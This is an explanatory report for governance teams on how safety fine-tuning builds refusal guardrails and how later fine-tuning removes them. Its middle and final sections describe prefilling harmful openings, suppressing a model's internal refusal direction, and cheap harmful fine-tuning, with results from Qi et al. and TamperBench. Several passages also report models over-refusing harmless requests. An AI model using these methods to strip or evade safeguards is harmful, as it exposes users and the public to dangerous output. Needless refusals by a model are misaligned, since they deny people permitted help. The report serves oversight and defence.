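# Safety fine-tuning and its guardrails: how they work, how further fine-tuning undoes them, and how non-specialists can check them

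## Fine-tuning and guardrails: the basic ideas

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and many tools for drafting, coding and customer service. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help building a weapon, and to answer others with care. Anything that keeps an AI system from giving harmful output is called a guardrail. Some guardrails are inside the model, and further training can weaken them. Companies, hospitals and public bodies routinely adapt general models to their own work by training them a little more on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. An organisation can therefore end up with a model whose guardrails nobody has tested since it was fine-tuned, even if the developer tested the original model thoroughly.

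The governance team, the people who must approve or oversee such a model, often has no training in machine learning. Its members can do their work without most of that training, but they need to know what fine-tuning changes.

### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a modest amount of code that calculates with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Training software, not an engineer, sets the weights. It compares the model's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights change only if somebody trains the model again or edits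 the file, so chatting with the model does not alter them.

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it knows; the software picks one, adds it to the text and starts over. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. To train a model on an example is to raise the probability of each token that really came next. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of fine-tuning as finding the weights that make this sum as large as possible:

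Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t in the desired answer, and the sum runs over every token of every training example. A developer teaching refusals and a customer teaching a house style for invoices can use the same formula with different examples. The formula has no term for safety, so ordinary fine-tuning includes nothing to preserve the guardrails unless someone adds it to the data or the method.

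Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the training text for today's leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information and continues text fluently but is an awkward assistant. When asked a question, it may answer or it may write five more questions, since either could plausibly follow.

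Instruction training makes the base model usable. Developers train it on requests paired with good answers, and usually also reward the answers that people prefer. Safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Developers often mix the two kinds of training, so the distinction between them isn't sharp. Safety fine-tuning produces a trained-in guardrail, which exists only as particular values of the model's weights, so engineers have no separate safety component to inspect or lock.

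Downstream fine-tuning is any training that comes after the developer's own safety fine-tuning, and the safety-trained model it begins with is the starting model. Benign fine-tuning has an ordinary purpose and uses harmless data, while harmful fine-tuning is meant to remove the guardrails. Both use tiny amounts of data compared with pretraining. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models for the National Research Council of Canada, using training sets that included one of 7,473 school maths problems and another of 2,201 science questions. A single department could easily carry out a project of that size.

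### Full fine-tuning and adapters

In full fine-tuning, the training software may change every weight in the model. This produces a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each fine-tuned version was another 350-gigabyte file. Hu and colleagues, then at Microsoft, developed a method that needs fewer computing resources, called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

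Models keep most of their weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A form an adapter with 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. The adapter's rank, 16 in this example, is chosen by whoever runs the training. When the model runs, it behaves as though the matrix were W + BA. Since B starts as all zeros, the model is identical to the starting model until training changes B.

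For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Some adapters are larger relative to the model. Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion numbers in a rank-256 adapter for the whole of an 8-billion-weight model from Llama, Meta's family of open models. That is close to 9% as many numbers as the model has weights.

A small adapter can make a large difference to a model. Multiplied together, B and A give a full grid of 4,096 by 4,096, so the adapter can shift all 16.8 million numbers at once, though only in a restricted range of patterns. The restriction matters little in practice. In experiments on small and medium-sized datasets, Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned just as well as full fine-tuning. So when a supplier (whoever fine-tuned the model or sells it, including an in-house technical team) says "we only trained an adapter and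 never touched the original weights", that may be true, but it is no evidence that the guardrails are intact.

Keeping the adapter as a separate file helps a reviewer, because removing it restores the starting model exactly. If an engineer instead merges the adapter, adding BA into W and saving the result, the new file looks like any other model file. A server can also hold one set of original weights with many adapters and switch adapters from one request to the next. For safety purposes, each combination is a different model, even if the customer is billed for only one.

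### Guardrails inside and outside the weights

An AI product usually has guardrails outside the model as well as those trained into it. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, might have a system prompt telling it to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. Adding these instructions requires no training, because the model processes them along with the rest of the text. The product may also have external filters, separate programs that block harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. Many of these filters are language models trained only to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable.

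Downstream fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can directly weaken guardrails that were trained into the model. It can also make system prompts less effective, because the model's tendency to follow them comes from training, and more training can reduce it. The pharmacy's fine-tuned chatbot could follow its instructions less reliably even if their wording stayed the same.

Fine-tuning the main model does not change external filters, which have their own weights or follow plain rules. However, the filters may have more to block afterwards. If the model now answers a request it used to refuse, only the filter can keep that answer from reaching the user. A polite refusal therefore does not show which guardrail produced it, and a good filter can hide the fact that the model has lost its own guardrails.

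Filters work only while someone keeps them running. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that anyone who has a model's weights can trivially switch off the filters supplied with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after a developer has released the weights. That seems right from the developer's side, but it is too pessimistic for an organisation that runs the model on its own servers. Such an organisation can install filters and keep them on, although the developer can no longer make it do so.

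### Three ways of obtaining a model

How much of this an organisation controls depends on how it came by the model. There are three common routes.

| Route | What the organisation has | Who can change the weights | Who controls the external filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's fixed model | Use of the model through an app or a programming interface | The provider | The provider, though the organisation can add its own |
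| Fine-tuning service | Use of a version trained on its own examples | The provider, using the customer's examples | The provider, though the organisation can add its own |
| Open-weight model | A copy of the weights | Anyone who has a copy, each in their own copy | Whoever runs the model |

The model on the first route is "fixed" only in the sense that the customer cannot change it. Providers replace and retire models on their own schedule. OpenAI promises on its *Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, and less for specialised and preview versions. A customer on this route can write a system prompt but cannot do downstream fine-tuning, so the provider creates the trained-in guardrails and is responsible for them.

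Responsibility is harder to assign when a model is fine-tuned through a provider's service. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), an early policy brief, explained that customers of these services update a model with their own data without access to its weights. The provider's computers make the change, but the customer's examples largely determine it. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through a provider's interface can override guardrails in hosted models too, so keeping the weights private is not enough to protect the guardrails.

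The availability of these services varies by provider and is changing. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains how customers can fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its closed models. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve service. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI models, extended fine-tuning of two older ones for current customers, as its employee davevoutila (2026) announced that February in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Models already fine-tuned through OpenAI's service will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A governance team may therefore be responsible for a model that the public still uses but that nobody can correct with further training on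 the same service.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, give an organisation the most control and the least outside help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that a developer cannot recall a released model. The developer also cannot make anyone install an improved version. The organisation or its supplier may fine-tune the copy it uses, and a stranger may have altered that copy before either of them downloaded it. A model fine-tuned through a large provider's paid service may also be open-weight. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that fine-tunes open models such as Llama 3.1, by either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The buyer of a finished product, such as a claims assistant, often cannot tell from the outside which of the routes its maker took.

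### The unsafe response rate

To test guardrails, testers send the model a list of harmful requests and measure the unsafe response rate, which is the share of those requests that get an unsafe answer. Suppose a team sends 200 harmful requests to a starting model and gets 6 unsafe answers. The rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. The team then fine-tunes the model on old customer-service letters, sends the same 200 requests and gets 30 unsafe answers, so the rate rises to 15%. Many papers call this figure the attack success rate, even when no attack was involved.

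Models usually give some harmful answers in tests even before they are fine-tuned. Vishnubhotla and colleagues put 1,840 harmful requests to an 8-billion-weight Llama model before fine-tuning it, and a second model, acting as judge, labelled 5.11% of the answers (about 94) harmful. It therefore makes sense to compare a fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers with its starting model's rate rather than with zero. A model could reach zero by refusing every request, so careful testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

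The rate also depends on which requests are on the list. Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew theirs from several published collections. The Llama model fine-tuned on school maths had a much lower rate than its starting model on one collection, but a higher rate on another. A supplier who had used only the first could honestly have reported that fine-tuning made the model safer. The choice of judge also affects the rate. One of the team's two judges checked for harmful content and the other for compliance with the request. The second generally gave higher figures, because a model can answer a harmful request without saying anything dangerous.

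A rate applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If somebody trains the model again or swaps the adapter, the old figure describes a model that is no longer in use. When training stops can also matter. In the Canadian experiments, harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data and less common in later passes. Two models built from the same starting model and the same examples could therefore get different results. The claim that "the guardrails hold" is incomplete unless the supplier states which requests the testers used, how they judged the answers, and which changes to the model came before the test.

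## How safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse

Before safety fine-tuning, a language model will attempt most of what users ask, including things it ought to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and safety-trained versions of two small open models. The unsafe response rate was 68.6% for the base version of Llama 2 and zero for the safety-trained version. For Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%. Both models are old now, but the drops show how much this training can do. Developers usually combine several methods of safety fine-tuning.

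### Learning from example refusals

The simplest method is supervised training. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a good answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. A request for help breaking into a house, for instance, might come with an answer that declines and suggests calling a locksmith. The training software tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

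L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the fine-tuning formula from the previous section with a minus sign in front, so reducing the loss means raising the probability of the example answer. L is the loss for one example, x is again the request, yₜ is the token at position t in the answer, and the logarithm is natural. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

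When a model is trained on example answers, the loss treats the developer's wording as the only right answer, so it can't score another refusal as nearly as good or a long lecture as worse. Good examples also take a lot of work to write. People often find it easier to compare two answers, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out, so much of safety training relies on comparisons.

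### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually starts with a model that has already had supervised training. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. For a harmful request that might be the refusal, and for a harmless one the helpful answer. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts them:

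P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time.

The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. The software also subtracts a penalty from the score, which grows as the model's probabilities drift from those it had before this phase. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and without a limit the main model can collapse into giving a single high-scoring answer. An example would be a chatbot that apologises and declines whatever the question.

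The comparisons can also come from an AI system. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares answers using a list of written principles. This saves a lot of human work, but the trained model inherits the mistakes in the comparisons. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI judges and found that they disagreed about a substantial fraction of individual answers.

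### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers with this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. P(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y. P₀(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy that the developer made before DPO began. The logarithm of their ratio, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The function σ is the same as before. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly training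 keeps the model close to the reference model.

At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The calculation goes:

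- difference between the log-ratios: 2 − (−1) = 3
- multiplied by β: 0.1 × 3 = 0.3
- σ(0.3) = 0.5744
- loss: −log 0.5744 = 0.554

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554. Each pair affects the weights in proportion to how badly the model ranks it. This factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 in this example. If the two log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.57, and the pair would change the weights more.

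The formula uses only the difference between the log-ratios, so values of +4 and +1 would also give a loss of 0.554, although the rejected answer would then be 2.7 times as likely as before training. DPO therefore teaches the model to rank one answer above another, and only a test of the finished model, not a low training loss, can prove that harmful answers have become rare.

### Training on written rules

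With RLHF and Constitutional AI, developers' written safety rules affect only the labels and are not shown to the model during training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a model the rules themselves. It suits reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without using safety data. It then puts the relevant safety rules into the system prompt and has a model work through requests, citing the rules in its chain of thought. A reward model that is given the rules filters out poor results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and uses the requests, reasoning and answers for ordinary supervised training. Because the prompts no longer contain the rules, the model has to learn them to reproduce the reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards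 answers that follow the rules. In OpenAI's tests, o1, which was trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones that resembled them.

Outside researchers have since built open versions. *STAR-1* (2025) sorts requests into eight categories of harm and gives each category its own rules, adapted from the usage policies published by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used the larger collection behind STAR-1, about 41,000 requests, to train six small models on reasoning written by stronger models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, which closely resembled what each model would have produced before the training.

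Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight answers to each request. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe. Training had changed how likely the models were to refuse but had not made refusal certain, even in models that could explain the relevant rule.

OpenAI said it used deliberative alignment on its o-series models, which include o1 and o3. More recent descriptions of the field are too general to show which mixture of methods went into a particular model. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the prevailing approach for reasoning models as making safe answers more likely, which could cover example refusals, preference training and much of OpenAI's method. Ma and colleagues call safety training a standard stage in the development of every frontier model. The rules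 in *STAR-1* don't show how a particular model was trained either, because a company that publishes a usage policy has not necessarily trained its models on the text.

### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models begin their refusals in much the same way. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to their 330 harmful instructions. They then made base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base Llama's unsafe response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the base Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making those opening words more likely.

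To check whether it had done so, they compared the two versions of each model one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far one set of probabilities is from another. At position k in an answer, it is:

D(k) = Σᵥ A(v) × log( A(v) / B(v) )

A(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v at that position, B(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum covers every token in the models' vocabulary. If the two models assign identical probabilities, D(k) is 0. Suppose only two openings are possible, "I" and "Sure". The safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15.

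The comparison requires giving both models the same text, so Qi and colleagues compared them on a prepared set of harmful answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the unsafe response rate of the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%. They called this concentration of safety training's effect in the first few tokens "shallow safety alignment".

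Their explanation lies in the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because nobody naturally answers half of a dangerous question and then declines. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is nothing harmful later in the answer to penalise. Nothing in the loss trains the model to keep refusing after the opening.

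Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, again found that models gave more unsafe answers as the harmful opening grew longer. They then trained models to recover from such openings, using some examples that began harmfully and switched to a refusal. During training, they also randomly disrupted the models' internal refusal signal. Across four families of open models and six kinds of attack, this training reduced the unsafe response rate by about 95%. The result suggests that shallowness comes from the usual training examples rather than a fixed limit of safety fine-tuning.

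In October 2026, Ma and colleagues took shallow alignment as established and made use of it. They trained models to begin each reply by assessing what the user wants, then writing a decision to comply or refuse. The effect of this training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first words of a refusal. On five sets of harmful conversations in which the request emerges over several messages, an 8-billion-weight Llama model's average share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. On the set written by human attackers, the share reached only 58.5%. The model also refused 20.4% of the harmless requests in one over-refusal test, up from 10.0%.

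### The refusal direction

Another group of researchers looked for refusal in the models' internal calculations. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Unlike weights, activations are temporary and change with each input. Mathematicians can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list is called a direction.

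In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found a single direction in each that governed refusal. When they suppressed it, the model answered harmful requests it had previously refused, and its other abilities barely changed. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too. One model, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

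Later work has both supported and complicated this result. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) strengthened the refusal direction in nine models. Yi-6B-Chat, which had been among the weakest at refusing, went from refusing 81.3% of harmful requests to 99.5%, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only half a point. The side effects were larger in the smallest model, where the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the direction carries over from one language to another, which suggests that refusal works similarly across languages.

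However, more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of directions that control it, with up to five independent dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

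Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. A model can therefore lose its safety refusals and still refuse fairly often, for example when a question lacks a necessary detail. A reviewer who saw only those refusals could easily think that the guardrails were working.

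### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. Researchers had often assumed that one direction represented both. Strengthening either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the team needed another test to tell them apart. They took a harmless instruction, added a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction generally did not.

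The team also published an online explanation, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, where a reader objected that the name "refusal direction" might be misleading because answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers partly agreed, replying that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly triggering the words that models have learned to use when they refuse. This would fit well with what Qi and colleagues found about opening tokens.

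Zhao and colleagues also examined models that had been fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The models no longer refused harmful requests, but their internal signal for harmfulness had changed very little. Software could therefore use that signal to block a request even when the model would answer it. On one open model, Qwen2, such a detector correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion to get around refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. The detector needs access to the model's activations, so customers who can use the model only through a provider's interface can't install one.

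The separation also appears in longer conversations. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested three open models with three methods of leading a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. As the conversations went on, the signal for harmfulness generally became clearer, but it remained only weakly related to the signal for refusal. Their evidence is less direct than that of Zhao and colleagues, because they inferred the refusal signal from the difference between successful and failed attacks and did not change the signals to test their effect.

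### What refusal training leaves in place

Refusal training mostly changes whether a model uses the knowledge it needs to answer harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction, the models could answer such requests without being given any new information, so they must have acquired the knowledge in pretraining. Jain and colleagues (2023) called the usual effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

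A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to answer. Two models could have the same dangerous knowledge even if one refuses every harmful request in a test and the other refuses none. If later training weakens the first model's tendency to refuse, the model doesn't have to relearn the dangerous material. This is a large part of why a small amount of further training can have a big effect on safety.

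Some developers try to suppress the knowledge itself after pretraining, an approach called unlearning, but it has not been very durable so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier techniques for making open models resist tampering and reported that several hundred steps of further training (updates of the weights), or fewer, could consistently undo them. They instead tried to prevent the model from learning the material in the first place.

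### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but be otherwise normal. Their software first searched every pretraining document for terms on a list. More than 91% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small language model then read the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the language model and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. Filtering with the small language model took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

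The standard test of this kind of knowledge is multiple choice, with four options per question, and a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version that did not show the model the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

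The filtered models also resisted further training more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered-out knowledge either, but it quickly weakened the main alternative, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

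Filtered models could still use the answer to a question when the researchers put a passage containing it into the prompt. Circuit breaking was better at preventing that, and the two methods together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood further training and a supplied passage at the same time. This weakness matters for any organisation that connects its model to web search or a document store, because a search could return what the developer filtered out. It could also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider that keeps its weights private could give only trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive research.

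The experiment has other limits. The models were small and deliberately not trained to compete with commercial ones, and the tests measured factual knowledge as a proxy for the ability to cause harm. Filtering also seems best suited to dangers that depend on specialised facts. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening message or encourage someone to hurt themselves, and a developer couldn't remove everything relevant to those harms without removing much of ordinary language. Developers still have to address those harms by teaching the model to refuse and using filters outside the model.

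Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so an organisation that obtains a finished model can't add this protection and depends on what the developer did and disclosed. By August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

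## How deliberate fine-tuning removes guardrails, and whether models can resist it

Someone who wants harmful answers from a safety-trained model usually only has to train it to stop refusing, because the knowledge is already in the model. This takes little training, and nobody has yet found a dependable way to prevent it in a model whose weights are public.

### Why a little training is enough

Harmful fine-tuning can use the same loss as any other supervised training, with example answers that comply instead of declining. If a safety-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.91 to the loss, while a token halfway through the answer with a probability of 0.8 adds only 0.22. Training pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, so much of its early effect falls on the opening words. Because alignment is shallow, safety fine-tuning also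 made most of its change to the opening words, which leaves harmful fine-tuning only a small change to reverse.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They added up the probabilities that each model gave to 22 ways of beginning a refusal. The total was between 0.52 and 0.92 before the training, depending on the model, and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. On three collections of requests for harmful computer code, the average unsafe response rate rose from 52% to 95%. The starting rate of 52% was already high, so these models' guardrails against harmful code were weak even before the training.

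After harmful fine-tuning, the models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Tian and colleagues trained simple detectors on the activations of three of the models, before and after the fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored above 0.97 in the later layers both times. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings about harmfulness and refusal. However, Tian and colleagues trained a new detector for each version of a model, and fine-tuning had turned the direction that represents harmfulness by an average of 54 degrees across the five models. A detector built for the starting model might therefore work poorly on the fine-tuned one.

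Tian and colleagues fine-tuned one model separately on three harmful datasets, two about code and one about harmful requests in general. The model trained on the general dataset had the highest unsafe response rate on all three code tests, between 92% and 98%. A reviewer therefore can't assume that harmful examples in one subject affect only the refusals in that subject.

Some of the damaged models still sounded careful. After training on one of the code datasets, a model began to refuse 83 of 110 harmful requests but then supplied harmful content anyway. A tester who only searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have counted those answers as safe. After training on the general dataset, the five models refused mostly harmless requests, fully refusing an average of 59% of those in an over-refusal test, up from 4%.

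### From ten examples to a standard test

The best-known early demonstration is by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. For less than $0.20, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds not among the ten. The service let them choose only the number of passes through the data, so the result did not require expert control of the training. Llama 2 also lost most of its guardrails after training on 100 harmful examples or fewer, although developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training.

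Both models are long out of date, and a demonstration on two models can't show how general the problem is. Later studies are hard to compare because researchers used different training data, tests and settings. A model might look resistant in one study only because the researchers chose settings that trained it badly.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test to deal with this. They applied it to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were base models, and five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model:

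- two used harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with an adapter
- six used harmful data, including plain full fine-tuning, a plain adapter and training in other languages
- one changed the model's activations while it ran and left the weights alone

For each combination of a model and a kind of tampering, software tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result, but only from versions that had lost no more than 10% of the original model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model's worst-case score W is then:

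W = max H(a, s), over all a and s for which C(a, s) ≥ 0.9 × C₀

Here a is the kind of tampering, s is the settings, H is the harmfulness of the tampered model, C is its capability score, and C₀ is that score before tampering. For example, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model started with a capability score of about 0.45, so a tampered version counted only if it still scored at least 0.405.

The limit on lost capability matters because a model can comply with every request and still be too damaged to help anyone. When the researchers removed the limit, the most harmful version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the capability test, down from 59%. Its low refusal rate would have made it look very dangerous, but it probably couldn't have given much practical help.

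The harmfulness score H is the average mark from a judge model, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A score of 0.74 therefore does not mean that 74% of the answers were unsafe. A model would score 0.5 if it refused half the requests and answered the rest perfectly, or if it gave a mediocre answer to every request. Llama chat models often scored a little higher after tampering than Llama base models. The chat models refused about as often, but their harmful answers were better written.

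All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective method averaged 0.84 across the models, while plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it could change every weight and 0.81 with an adapter, so attackers gain little from the more elaborate methods. In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues also trained adapters on harmful data for models with 32 and 70 billion weights. These models scored 0.86 and 0.93, so their greater size did not protect them.

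These results are for a determined attacker, who can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best, so they don't predict what will happen when a company fine-tunes a model once on its own letters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the harmfulness scores, though by less, and the next section examines why. One Mistral chat model already scored 0.64 before any tampering, so tampering didn't cause all of the harmfulness. The test does show that, at least for open models of this size, refusal training alone won't stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

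### What fine-tuning services check

A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers has more defenses than one that releases them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual defenses as filtering the training data, testing the finished model and moderating the model's use. An honest customer may run into either of the first two when a training job fails.

According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each new fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The customer can look up the results in the record of the training job.

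The guide doesn't give the thresholds. It also describes a fixed limit rather than a comparison with the starting model, so a fine-tuned model could presumably become much less safe and still pass. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests for their intended use.

OpenAI also appears to screen training data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, customers complain that the company rejected files they considered harmless, calling them unsafe without explaining what had triggered the block. These complaints are weak evidence about how well the filter works, but they suggest that a rejected file isn't proof of bad intent.

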